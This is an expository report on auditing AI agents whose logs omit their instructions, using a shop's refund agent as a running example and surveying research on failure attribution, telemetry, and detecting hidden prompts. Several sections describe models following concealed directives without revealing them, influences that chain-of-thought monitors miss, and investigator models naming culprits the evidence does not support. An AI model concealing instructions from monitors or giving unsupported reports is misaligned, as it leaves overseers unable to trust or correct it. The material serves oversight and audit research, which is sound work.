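$$\text{if some } f \in F_\pi \text{ is missing from } \widehat{F}(s;L) \text{ for every } s \in S_\pi, \text{ then } \pi(L) = \bot$$

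The proof is short. An auditor can decide the policy only if every field it requires appears somewhere in the record of the relevant steps. If a required field was saved for none of those steps, combining everything the record kept about them cannot supply it. Nian and colleagues say the result is not deep, but it means that logging more events of the same kind will not help. If the harness never saves prompts, a record of forty thousand refunds is no better than a record of forty for deciding a policy that requires them.

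Suppose the shop has five policies for its refund agent. Monday's record shows that the agent looked up every order before paying. The last column adds the system prompt used for each call and the author of each line. The orchestrator wrote the receipt exception.

| Policy | What it requires | Monday's record | With the prompt and its author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No single refund exceeds $200 | Amounts | Comply | Comply |
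| 2. The agent looks up the order before it pays | Order of tool calls | Comply | Comply |
| 3. The agent skips proof of purchase only when its prompt allows it | Text of the prompt | Undecidable | Comply |
| 4. Only the orchestrator or the refunds manager writes to the prompt | Author of each line | Undecidable | Comply |
| 5. The refunds manager approves each exception before the agent uses it | Approval and its time | Undecidable | Undecidable |

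Monday's record is enough to decide two of the five policies, a decidability rate of 0.4. Adding the prompt and its author makes four decidable and raises the rate to 0.8. Policy 5, which determines whether the shop permitted the refunds, is still undecidable because the orchestrator's name on a line does not show whether a manager had agreed to it. The rate counts every policy equally, so an operator with a threshold of 0.75 would pass without knowing whether the refunds were permitted. A list of the undecidable policies would be more useful to an auditor than the rate.

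Proposition 1 can also be misapplied when a rule offers alternatives. If a policy required either a receipt or a manager's approval, a saved receipt would show compliance even if the log had no field for approvals. Someone who listed both fields as required would wrongly call that policy undecidable. The proposition does not guarantee that a record with all the required fields is sufficient. If the harness had saved the prompt for just one of the forty refunds, the record would contain the required field, but policy 3 would still be undecidable for the other thirty-nine.

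In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a follow-up to the framework, Zhao (2026) avoids both problems by proving a result about whole histories instead of fields. As in the two-run test, suppose the same records fit one history in which a claim is true and another in which it is false. Any rule that uses only those records must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong for one history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the other, so a rule that is never wrong must return "undecidable".

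In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) checked logs against the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which governs health information in the United States, and marked each basic fact as true, false or unknown. A fact could be unknown because it needed human judgment, lay in the future, concerned past events that nobody had logged, or was in a log at another site, as the orchestrator's line may be. Their algorithm checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns the rest to be checked later. They estimated that it could check every condition automatically in 17 of the rule's 84 clauses on sending information, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. New log entries can show that an unknown fact is true or false, but they can't change a fact already marked as either. For policy 5, the only question left would be whether the manager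 approved the exception before the first refund, which the auditor could ask the manager.

Undecidable verdicts should be reported separately from both passes and violations. *Operational Identity* (2026) warns that reporting them together with passes would let a system that nobody can examine look compliant. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) found that missing information can also lead to false alarms. They had one model write a short account of each agent's run and a second model check policies against that account alone. The second model had to answer yes or no, although it could express doubt in a separate suspicion score. In a set of telephone support cases where customers could also operate tools, the accounts often left out who had taken an action, which caused most of the false alarms on a policy about roaming.

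In the same study, for policies about recorded actions, the checking model did at least as well with a short account as with the full trajectory. But the researchers had removed the system prompts from every run, and scripts computed the right answers for these policies from what was left. The result therefore applies to rules like policies 1 and 2 and provides little evidence about the other three.

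### When the record is silent

If an auditor finds no exception to the receipt rule in the refund agent's record, either nobody gave one or one was given but not logged. Nian and colleagues note the same ambiguity in their lifecycle metric, which cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that happened without leaving a trace.

How much silence tells an auditor depends on how reliably the record would have captured an instruction. Let $p$ be the auditor's prior probability that someone gave the instruction, and $d$ the probability that it would appear in the record if someone had. If the record contains no false entries, then

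$$P(\text{given} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

The refund agent's harness has no field for the orchestrator's instructions, so $d = 0$ and the absence of a logged instruction leaves the probability at $p$. With $p = 0.2$ and a logger that catches 95% of instructions, the same absence would lower the probability from 20% to about 1.2%. That is good evidence that no instruction was given, but the record is still not complete for the question, because the logger could have missed one.

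Zhao gives an invented example of a firm whose policy requires a person to approve certain emails through a central server. An agent sent two such emails. For the first, the server's log covers the whole period in which someone could have approved it and contains no approval, so the email violated the policy. For the second, the firm lost the relevant hour of the log in a storage migration. No surviving record contains an approval, but there may have been one, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao recommends reporting the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

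A claim that every action in a group complied takes less evidence to refute than to support. One proven violation refutes "every refund on Monday complied", even if half the other records are missing. Supporting that claim takes evidence that each known refund complied and that the agent made no others.

Nian and colleagues suggest that markers at the start and end of each phase may help, but leave open how to measure this. At the shop, the harness could write one entry when it began to assemble the prompt, another for each source it consulted, and a last one when it finished. On a normal day, the entry for temporary exceptions would read "none". An auditor could then tell an empty field from a missing one, and a start marker with no matching end marker would point to a crash or a lost entry. But the markers cover only the sources the harness knows about, so they would look normal even if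 the provider added text after the harness had finished.

An operator can also avoid the ambiguity by changing the rule to "No exception is valid unless the log contains the manager's approval." An auditor can always check that rule from the log alone. The operator then bears the consequences of a missing entry, and is also best placed to prevent one. But the auditor still would not know whether the manager had agreed on Monday, and an honest employee whose logger failed would be in breach.

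### Judging the action alone

An auditor can judge some actions without seeing the instructions, because some rules apply no matter who gave the order. OpenAI's models have a small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, according to the company's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a short list of "hard constraints", things that Claude should never do. *MobileGrail* (2026), on the safety of agents that operate phones, treats sending a sexually harassing message as unsafe even if the user specified both the words and the recipient.

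For rules like these, such as Policy 1, whether an action breaks the rule depends only on the action, so an accurate record of the action is complete enough to judge it. If the shop's receipt rule also allowed no exceptions, Monday's record would be enough to find forty violations, and the orchestrator's line would not excuse any of them. Checking actions first takes little effort and stops an operator from using a lost prompt as a reason to postpone every verdict.

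The objection fails when permission depends on an instruction, as it does for many ordinary actions. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to insult them. The default policy against abuse would rule this out, but the model should generally do as the user asks. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, compare two agents that receive the same request to delete a file. In one case the deletion is a clean-up that an authorised user wants, and in the other it is an attack. They conclude that whether an action is secure depends on its context, including whose instruction led to it and what the user was trying to achieve.

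In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) say that an action exceeds its authority when $\mathrm{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A$, where $\mathrm{auth}(a)$ is the authority the action uses and $A$ is the authority the user granted. Since $A$ does not appear in the text of the action, no test of that text alone can detect the excess. They add that $A$ is usually missing from the model's input too. If so, saving the whole prompt would reduce the problem but not remove it, which matches what happened with policy 5.

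*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gives an agent the same request in two simulated companies, one whose records permit it and one whose records do not, and repeats this across 100 such pairs. For instance, an agent might have to pay an invoice to a new recipient under a policy that lets it open the recipient's confidential bank details only if someone has verified the recipient. Opening them is acceptable in one company and a violation in the other, though the tool call is identical. In the companies that did not permit the request, 78.3% of violations were early looks at protected information, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions made after the agent had gathered enough evidence. An auditor who checked only whether the agent finally refused the request would have missed most of these violations. The deciding fact in these tests was in a business record rather than an instruction, so they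 show that an auditor needs context in general, of which instructions are one part.

Sometimes the missing text contains the rule the agent broke. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reproduces an AI judge's reasons for failing several customer service runs in which the agent had done what the customer wanted. In two of those runs, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which the company's policy prohibited. Someone who read these two conversations without the policy would see nothing wrong.

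Even when the action alone proves a violation, it does not show whom to blame or what to fix. If the receipt rule had no exceptions, the shop might see forty violations, conclude that the refund agent's model was unreliable, and replace it. The orchestrator could then give the new model the same line the following Monday. Zhao and Lin have some direct evidence that instructions matter for repair. On 12 tasks with restricted records, they told agents which checks to make, without revealing the results. Before this change, the four models handled between 30.6% and 86.1% of pairs correctly. Afterward, each handled at least 97.2% correctly. An auditor who finds that an agent opened a bank record too early therefore needs to know whether its prompt mentioned the check. If it did not, adding a sentence to the prompt may be enough.

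## How much do investigators lose when they cannot see an agent's inputs?

Investigators may be able to work out why an agent failed from its messages alone, because agents often repeat or paraphrase what they have read. To measure how often this is possible, researchers take failed runs whose cause they already know, hide part of the record and ask a language model to find the fault. In this task, called failure attribution, the model has to name the component that caused the failure, the step where it happened, or both.

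### Hiding the inputs of 220 failed runs

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures most directly how much investigators lose when they cannot see an agent's inputs. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, produced 85. Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs a fixed team, produced 91, and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software, produced 44.

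The researchers placed a program between each system and its language model to save every request and response. The record of each step therefore contains the agent's complete input and its output. Separate metadata describes the whole run, including the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

Three people with at least a year's experience of building and debugging such systems then labelled each run with the responsible component and the decisive step, the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier meant to catch such errors lets it through, they blame the verifier, because the run could have recovered until then. The labellers often disagreed at first, scoring 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They settled the uncertain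 cases by discussion.

GPT-4o, working as an agent, was the main investigator in the tests. It could read the outputs of all steps, open the full input and output of any one step, and submit an answer. It also had the correct answer to the original task or, for the software tasks, the test results. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record.

| What the investigator could see | Named the right component | Named the right step |
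|---|---|---|
| Inputs, outputs and metadata | 66% | 30% |
| Inputs and outputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

A simpler method, which gave GPT-4o the whole record in a single prompt, lost about as much. Its accuracy fell from 62% to 51% for components and from 28% to 16% for steps.

The paper's headline claim is that full traces improve accuracy "by up to 76%". This is the relative gain in finding the step, where accuracy rose from 17% to 30%, or by about 29 runs out of 220. Chen and colleagues also conclude that missing information hurts the search for the step more than the search for the component, but the two scores rose by almost the same amount, 13 and 12 percentage points. The relative gains, 76% and 22%, differ mainly because the step score started much lower.

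None of these conditions removed only the instructions. Removing the inputs also removed the messages and tool results that each agent had read, but left a copy of the agents' prompts in the metadata. That overlap may be why investigators lost only 13 points without both, although they lost 7 without the metadata and 11 without the inputs. The experiment gives a fair estimate of what a developer loses by logging only outputs. It is much less informative about an auditor missing only one line of a system prompt, who could lose nothing or, as with the forty refunds, the whole explanation.

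### Why full records still leave most steps unfound

Even when everything was visible, the investigator named the wrong step in about 70% of runs. Some of these errors may have occurred because the steps were hard to label, since experienced people also disagreed about which one was decisive. Early mistakes were also harder to find. In Magentic-One, the investigator found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan or a wrongly assigned task may cause no visible trouble until much later. That is discouraging for anyone looking for a bad instruction in a system prompt, which is in the agent's input from the first step.

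The investigator also had the correct answer to the task, which an auditor may lack. Without that answer, its accuracy fell to 59% for components and 26% for steps.

Letting the investigator re-run the system helped a little, raising step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs, and component accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. The investigator chose up to three suspect steps. For each one, it replayed the run to that point, edited the agent's input to steer it away from the suspected mistake, and watched the next three steps. The replay stopped there because many failures came from flaws in the system's design, which one correction might not overcome. It could therefore show that a step had contributed to the failure, but not that correcting it would have saved the run. A faithful replay also requires the original input. If the shop replayed Monday's conversations from the saved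 messages, it would leave out the orchestrator's line and so test an agent with different instructions.

### An older benchmark without inputs

Researchers have tested failure attribution without inputs since the Who&When benchmark appeared in 2025. Its logs of 184 failed runs record what the agents produced but not what they received. Chen and colleagues reviewed all 184 and judged that in at least 21% of them (about 39), a developer could not reliably find the cause from the outputs alone. They give few details of how they decided this. In the example they print, they re-ran the original system to restore the missing inputs, which made an ambiguous failure fairly easy to locate. A second run of a language model can differ from the first, so the restored inputs are good evidence of what the agent saw but may not be an exact copy.

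The same model's published scores on Who&When were 51% to 54% for the component and 12.5% to 13.5% for the step. The outputs-only results on the new benchmark are close to these, which is some evidence that the low scores are not peculiar to that benchmark.

Researchers still test without inputs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026) defines a run's transcript as the sequence of the agents' outputs. That is reasonable for studying systems whose inputs nobody can get, but it makes it hard to tell how much of a poor score comes from the record, because "a thin record and a weak method produce the same number" (Zhao, Li and colleagues, *CatchBench*, 2026).

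### Stronger models and better methods

When no inputs are visible, newer models do much better than GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues used 126 of the Who&When runs, on which a random guess finds the decisive step 12% of the time. GPT-5.5 found it in 45%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which they tested separately, scored between 45% and 50% in repeated trials. GPT-4o found the step in only about 15% of a sample of the same runs, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* by Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026). Newer models do not always score better, however. On the same 126 runs, *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 18% for GPT-5 and 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.

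At least 21% of the Who&When runs were impossible to attribute from their outputs, and the true share could be a good deal higher. If it is 21%, a perfect investigator could still get about 79% right. The best models miss about half, so missing inputs probably do not account for all their errors.

Better methods can also make up for missing inputs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested several methods on TraceElephant, giving them the agents' outputs but not the inputs or the correct answers. One method, ErrorProbe, has a model analyse the run and then verify its diagnosis. With GPT-4o, it found the right step in 27% of the Captain-Agent runs and 28% of the Magentic-One runs. Chen and colleagues' investigator, using the same model and also without the correct answers, scored 25% and 26% even though it had the inputs. The later test used only about 45 runs from each system, so a difference of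 two points means little. Still, it suggests that missing inputs do not always lower accuracy by 13 points, which is what one method lost. Running one strong method with and without the inputs would give a cleaner estimate.

Even specialised methods miss most of the decisive steps in TraceElephant. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a system to recognise these steps from a language model's internal calculations. It found 36% of them in Captain-Agent and 27% in Magentic-One, compared with 13% and 6% for random guesses.

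The same system scored 91% on another benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, but those failures are artificial. The benchmark's makers caused each one by adding an instruction to an agent's prompt at one step of a run that had been going well (Xu and Gao, 2026, *Auditing Failure Attribution*). Xu and Gao trained a simple word-counting program that looked at each step separately. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent system, whereas GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found it in 56% to 59%. The program could not compare a step with the rest of the run, so it must have detected the wording that the added instruction produced.

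These runs closely resemble the refund case. The agent erred because its prompt instructed it to, and the benchmark labels that agent and step as the source of the failure. An investigator could therefore get a perfect score by finding where each instruction took effect, without realising that the instruction existed.

High scores on planted errors may also not carry over to natural ones. On a third benchmark, a similar program by Xu and Gao found 66% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones.

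### Finding the failure but not its origin

Many operators keep telemetry, which may contain little more than each step's type, status and order. OpenTelemetry, a common standard for it, makes recording the text of prompts optional. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested whether such records are enough to find where a fault began.

The benchmark consists of simple, generated runs in which a system had to update one ticket, document or order. It has 96 clean runs and 216 faulty ones. In the faulty runs, one of nine components picked a reference to the wrong item. The reference was valid, so nothing looked wrong at first. Several steps later, the system looked up the reference and updated the wrong item, and a final check found the mismatch. The faulty runs form 108 pairs, and the two runs in a pair differ only in where the wrong reference entered.

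Zhu and Pu then made six versions, or views, of each run's record, each keeping different fields. Because every view describes the same run, any change in a model's score between views comes from the evidence it was given. They tested five models and scored detection with F1, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms.

With the full record, all five models detected almost every failure. In faulty runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also found the step where the fault began 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 90%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 85% and Qwen 3.7 Max 34%. With the OpenTelemetry-compatible view, detection stayed between 99.5% and 100%, but no model found the origin in more than 0.5% of faulty runs. The models named the right component about one time in nine, no better than guessing. In 99% of cases they blamed the update to the wrong item, which was a symptom of the fault.

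Zhu and Pu hid one kind of information at a time to find out which kinds mattered. Hiding the chosen reference reduced every model's accuracy at identifying the fault's origin to zero. Hiding the information that linked references to actual items lowered accuracy by 19 to 80 points, depending on the model. But when they hid the tools' inputs and the changes the tools made, four of the five models did as well as before or better. A longer log can evidently distract an investigator with the fault's consequences.

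### What the synthetic design decided in advance

The test design made detection easy, because every faulty run ended with a failed check and the OpenTelemetry view kept that check's status. An auditor of the forty refunds would have no such signal. The payment tool did what the agent asked and reported success each time, so similar telemetry from the shop would look normal.

The drop in accuracy also follows partly from the design. Once Zhu and Pu hid the chosen reference, the two runs in each pair left identical records, which they confirmed for all 108 pairs. An investigator who gives the same answer to identical records can be right about at most one of the two, so accuracy could not have exceeded 50%. It fell to zero because of how the models responded. In 98% of cases they chose the step where the system looked up the wrong reference, which was never the origin.

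The paper reports the same result for a view compatible with OpenInference, a related standard for AI applications. Zhu and Pu built both views from the same limited set of general fields, so the second result does not independently confirm the first. An operator who records prompts and tool results in either format would have more evidence than either view contains.

Two further tests suggest that the problem extends beyond this kind of fault. In a small second experiment, one of several components accepted evidence that it should have questioned. GPT-5.6 Sol found the origin of the fault in 92% of 25 faulty runs when it had the full record, and in none when the record omitted the faulty decision. Here too, the runs in each group were designed to be identical once that decision was hidden.

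The other test used 218 natural failures from TraceElephant. The five models found the decisive step in 10% to 24% of them with full records, and in none after Zhu and Pu blanked out the content. This was harsher than removing only the inputs, because it also removed what the agents wrote. Random guesses would have found a few steps, so the models probably often refused to answer or gave invalid answers when the content was blanked out. The scores with full records are lower than GPT-4o's 30%, even though the models are newer, but Zhu and Pu cut each request to 3,000 characters and used a different procedure.

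*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with 143 real agent traces. Given each step's name, status and attributes, GPT-4o came within two steps of the labelled error in 18% of the traces and never identified the exact step.

### When an investigator should decline to answer

Zhu and Pu also tested whether models decline to name an origin when the record lacks the information needed to identify it. They gave the models pairs of identical records from runs with different origins and told them to report insufficient evidence if the record did not support a single answer.

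When the records contained very little, no model named an origin. When they were detailed but still identical, the models behaved very differently. The table also shows what happened after Zhu and Pu told the models to rule out other possible origins before answering, and how often each model declined to answer when the record did identify the origin.

| Model | Named an origin without enough evidence | Same, when told to rule out alternatives | Declined when the record was sufficient | Same, when told to rule out alternatives |
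|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The records were identical by design, but the differences between models are a finding. DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max would have given an auditor a culprit every time, however little the evidence supported it. GPT-5.6 Sol was more careful, but it declined to answer a quarter of the questions it could have answered, and a third after the stricter instruction. These rates may not hold for other records. On a fresh set of runs of the same kind, the stricter instruction also reduced DeepSeek-V4-Pro's unsupported answers. An audit team could test its own tools the same way by giving them two cases with different causes and identical records.

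Auditors of real systems face the further problem that their list of possible origins may be incomplete. Zhu and Pu gave the models a list of components and steps to choose from, and it included the true origin of every faulty run. A list made from the refund agent's record would include the agent, the customer and the payment tool but not the orchestrator, so a model that had to choose from it could not give the right answer even by guessing.

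### Why more records of the same kind do not help

Suppose the auditor at the shop decides to read all forty refunds instead of one. Let $O$ be the explanation that the agent obeyed a hidden order, and $D$ the explanation that it disobeyed the written policy on its own. For a record $L$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(O \mid L)}{P(D \mid L)} = \frac{P(L \mid O)}{P(L \mid D)} \times \frac{P(O)}{P(D)}$$

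The last fraction is the odds before the auditor reads anything. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two explanations predict the record. If they predict it equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. An auditor who thought a hidden order was 20% likely before reading the record should still think it is 20% likely afterward.

Reading more records does not help the auditor if each one is equally likely with or without a hidden order. If the records are independent given their cause, the auditor multiplies their likelihood ratios, and the product of forty ratios of one is still one. But if each refund were 1.1 times as likely under a hidden order, forty of them would multiply the odds by about 45 and raise the probability of a hidden order from 20% to about 92%.

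Whether the ratio is 1 depends on what the auditor means by disobedience. If the agent forgot the receipt check at random on one small claim in twenty, it would almost never skip it forty times in a row, so the forty records would be strong evidence of a common cause. That cause could be an order, but the model might also have learned in training to approve small claims without a receipt, or might misread the policy the same way each time. Either habit would produce the same forty refunds as the orchestrator's line, so Monday's records can't distinguish a hidden order from a habit. Records from other days might help, since a habit should also appear on days when the orchestrator added nothing to the prompt.

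The prior can also make an investigator look more skilful than it is. If agents acted on their own in 80% of such cases, a tool that always blamed the agent would be right 80% of the time without reading anything. Its accuracy would fall if hidden orders became more common. An auditor who has only the prior to go on can honestly report it and where it came from, and say that the record did not change it.

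Only evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other can change the odds. A reliable log from the orchestrator would probably be enough.

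## Can a missing instruction be recovered from what the agent said and did?

If the orchestrator's log is gone, the auditor of the forty refunds can still look for traces of the orchestrator's line in the agent's written reasoning, its replies and the model's internal calculations, and for indirect signs of it in other logs. Some of this evidence is strong enough to show that the input on file is incomplete. Working out what the missing text said is harder, and none of this evidence can show who authorised it.

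### The agent's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool, and a harness can save that text. Nobody told the refund agent to hide its instructions, so it may have mentioned the exception in its reasoning on Monday.

Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026), in *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, tested a harder case, in which the system prompt told the model not to refer to its instructions. They wrote 100 pairs of system prompts and ran them on eight reasoning models. The prompts in each pair shared a topic and a user question, but one contained a harmless directive and the other a harmful one. For example, when a user asked about long-term investments, the harmless directive steered the model toward diversified index funds and the harmful one toward a portfolio of three to five stocks.

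Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as a monitor. It read only the reasoning, gave a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and wrote its best guess at the hidden directive. Shi and colleagues then used a list of 25 phrase patterns to find and exclude every run whose reasoning openly mentioned instructions. In the remaining runs with harmful directives, the monitor's guess named the directive's specific target 82% of the time. In control runs with no directive, 11.7% of its guesses matched the directive that the researchers might have planted. The monitor was therefore doing more than describing what the assistant recommended.

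The reasoning contained information that the final answer did not. On matched items, the monitor named the target in 80.6% of cases from the reasoning but in only 58.2% from the answer alone. The 58.2% is still fairly high, probably because these directives told the model what to recommend, and an answer that followed them would normally include that recommendation. Similarly, the refund agent's forty small refunds without receipts suggest a rule about small refunds and receipts.

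Harmless directives were much harder to detect than harmful ones. In runs that did not openly mention instructions, the monitor flagged 94.7% of those with harmful directives and 64.7% of those with harmless ones. For four of the eight models, its suspicion scores did little or no better than chance at separating runs with a harmless directive from runs with none. When the monitor guessed at a harmless directive, it named the target 72% of the time. But it also offered a guess in 57% of the control runs, which had no directive, so a plausible guess is not evidence that an instruction existed.

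How strongly a flag indicates a hidden directive depends on the model that produced the reasoning. With Qwen3-14B, the monitor flagged 64% of runs with a harmless directive and 5% of controls. A flag on that model multiplies the odds of a hidden directive by almost 13, which would raise an auditor's estimate from 20% to 76%. With GLM-5.1, the monitor flagged 59% of runs with a harmless directive and 65% of controls, so a flag would lower the same estimate slightly, to about 18%. An auditor therefore needs control runs from the model under investigation before interpreting a flag.

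The harmful directives may have been conspicuous because they fitted the expert role in the prompt poorly, rather than because they were harmful. In a follow-up with two models, Shi and colleagues varied harm and fit separately. When they analysed both factors together, a poor fit predicted higher suspicion, while harm had no clear effect. This is tentative, because judges rated even the harmful directives that fitted the role as only mildly harmful. If this holds, auditing ordinary businesses would be harder. A temporary exception for small refunds suits a customer service agent, so the agent's reasoning might show little sign of conflict.

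### Influences that the reasoning omits

A detail in the input can also change what a model does without appearing in its reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models tasks that included an irrelevant detail, such as a remark that people had criticised one of two airlines for its labour practices. The prompt either mentioned the detail in passing or instructed the model to act on it without saying so. A monitor based on GPT-5 then judged from the reasoning whether the detail had influenced the model. The table counts only cases in which the model's behaviour had changed.

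| Task | Detected when the prompt gave an instruction | Detected when the detail appeared in passing |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices between two options | 62% | 16% |
| Ratings of essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini |
| Programming with a free choice of library | 94% | 93% |

Detection fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of the four tasks, the everyday choices and the multiple-choice questions. In the multiple-choice task, the detail was a pattern in where the correct answers appeared in the worked examples. Models followed this pattern without mentioning it.

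Duzan and Stickland told this monitor exactly which detail to look for, so an auditor without the instruction would probably do worse. The missing prompt can also affect how informative the reasoning is. When a system prompt asked models to focus on practical factors, as a developer might reasonably do, detection in the everyday choices fell from 16% to 5%, although the models changed their choices almost as often as before. Detection improved when a model had to connect several facts before it could act on the detail, rising from 12% to 51% on the subset of everyday choices that the researchers could rewrite this way.

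The orchestrator's line is a direct instruction, which models in this study often revealed even when told not to. A payment vendor's remark that its tool needs no proof of purchase below $200 is closer to a passing detail. If the refund agent's reasoning mentions neither, an auditor has more reason to doubt that the agent received the instruction than that it received the remark.

An agent's visible reasoning may also become less useful for recovering missing instructions over time. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it.

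### Testing whether a prompt has changed

An auditor who can query a service may be able to tell whether its system prompt differs from a known one. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) used Prompt Detective, a test that Levin and colleagues had developed to find unauthorised copies of system prompts. The auditor asks the service and a reference system with a known prompt the same questions several times. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averages the lists for each system and measures how similar the two averages are. It then repeatedly shuffles the answers to each question between the two systems and measures the similarity again each time. If the shuffled sets are almost never as far apart as the real ones, the auditor concludes that the prompts differ.

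Kröger and Barkett compared neutral prompts with versions that added a religious or political slant. The test was right in 95% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and topic. It was right in all 50 comparisons involving Grok 4's long, published prompt, though these used only one altered version.

The test can show that the prompts are distinct or that the evidence is insufficient, but not what the new prompt contains. Kröger and Barkett warn that even typos in a prompt can produce a detectable difference, and their method assumes that the underlying model hasn't changed. A positive result might therefore come from a new refund rule, a corrected spelling or a model update.

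Timing is a bigger problem for the shop. If it had run the test every morning with questions about small refunds, Monday's answers would probably have stood out and shown when the change happened. Testing the agent now would show only whether today's prompt differs from the one on file. The auditor could compare Monday's saved conversations with those from the week before, but Prompt Detective compares answers to identical questions, and the customers would have made different complaints. Forty refunds is also a small sample. *You've Changed* (2025) used 3,000 generated book reviews for each version of the system prompt to test whether an added instruction changed the tone of a model's output.

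Auditors can mistake a changed prompt for a changed model. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave each of five unchanged models three different system messages. An established test that compares the text of replies wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, and another text-based test did so in 8. For three of the five models, a system message containing only a blank space caused the first test to make this error. The researchers' own test, which compares models by which of several equivalent tools they pick, gave one false alarm.

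So if a text-based test detects a difference and the tool-choice test does not, the provider has more likely changed the prompt than the model. Wang and colleagues found that pattern on four of five commercial services that appeared to be adding hidden text, but they could not check what the services were running. The tool-choice test works partly because its requests are neutral. An instruction about a particular tool, such as one to skip the receipt lookup, could change the agent's choices directly.

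### Does the prompt on file explain the reply?

With the model's weights, an auditor can ask how likely the agent's actual reply was under the prompt on file. A language model writes in tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. For a reply $r$ made of tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and an input $x$,

$$P(r \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

Software can compute this probability in one pass through the model, without generating a new reply. A low value means little by itself, because any long reply is improbable. If the model gave every token in a 100-token reply a probability of 0.9, the whole reply would have a probability of about 0.00003. The probability is useful for comparing how likely the same reply is under different inputs.

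Suppose a short reply approving a $60 refund without a receipt has probability 0.001 under the shop's prompt on file. The auditor adds a candidate line, "Skip proof of purchase for orders under $200 this week," and the probability rises to 0.5, making the reply 500 times as likely.

That is strong evidence that the prompt on file was incomplete, but not strong evidence that the missing instruction was that particular line. The reply might also have a probability of 0.5 given a notice that the receipt system was down, an order to clear the backlog of small claims, or a rule that regular customers need no receipt. Suppose the auditor began with an 80% belief that the prompt on file was complete and gave each of these four candidates 5%. After the reply, the probability that the prompt was complete falls to 0.8%, but the four candidates are still equally likely, at about 25% each.

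Other conversations may help the auditor choose between the candidates. If the agent asked for a receipt on a $210 claim that Monday, the $200 exception explains this better than a broken receipt system does. The auditor also has to avoid inventing a candidate just to fit the reply. A prompt ordering the agent to send exactly that reply would make its probability close to 1, higher than under any realistic candidate, even though nobody would have written such a prompt. One safeguard is to choose candidates using half of Monday's conversations and test them on the other half.

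This calculation can also help show whether the agent had received a hidden order or just had a habit of approving small claims, which Monday's messages alone could not settle. If the agent had learned the habit in training, approvals without receipts should also be fairly likely under the prompt on file. If they are very unlikely under that prompt in all forty conversations, a habit is a poor explanation. However, the auditor must use the same model version and settings and include any text that the provider adds. Otherwise, the auditor may mistake the effect of the provider's date line or a model update for an order from the orchestrator.

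### Checks that providers can prepare in advance

Researchers have built more sensitive versions of this comparison for inference verification, which checks whether a provider ran the model and input it claims. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a small fingerprint of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The fingerprint encodes the 128 largest values in the final layer and takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens of output. A verifier later runs the claimed input and the reply through the same model and compares the values.

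Rounding differences between computers prevent an exact match, so Ong and colleagues allow up to 38 mismatches among the 128 values. Honest runs on different hardware and software produced at most 28. They then generated replies with hidden instructions to advertise a vitamin supplement, avoid the subjects of homelessness and poverty, or praise tacos, and checked the replies against inputs without those instructions. Every reply had at least 67 mismatches, so the check caught them all. Ong and colleagues add that minor changes to a prompt are significantly harder to detect. They do not say whether one extra sentence in a long system prompt counts as minor.

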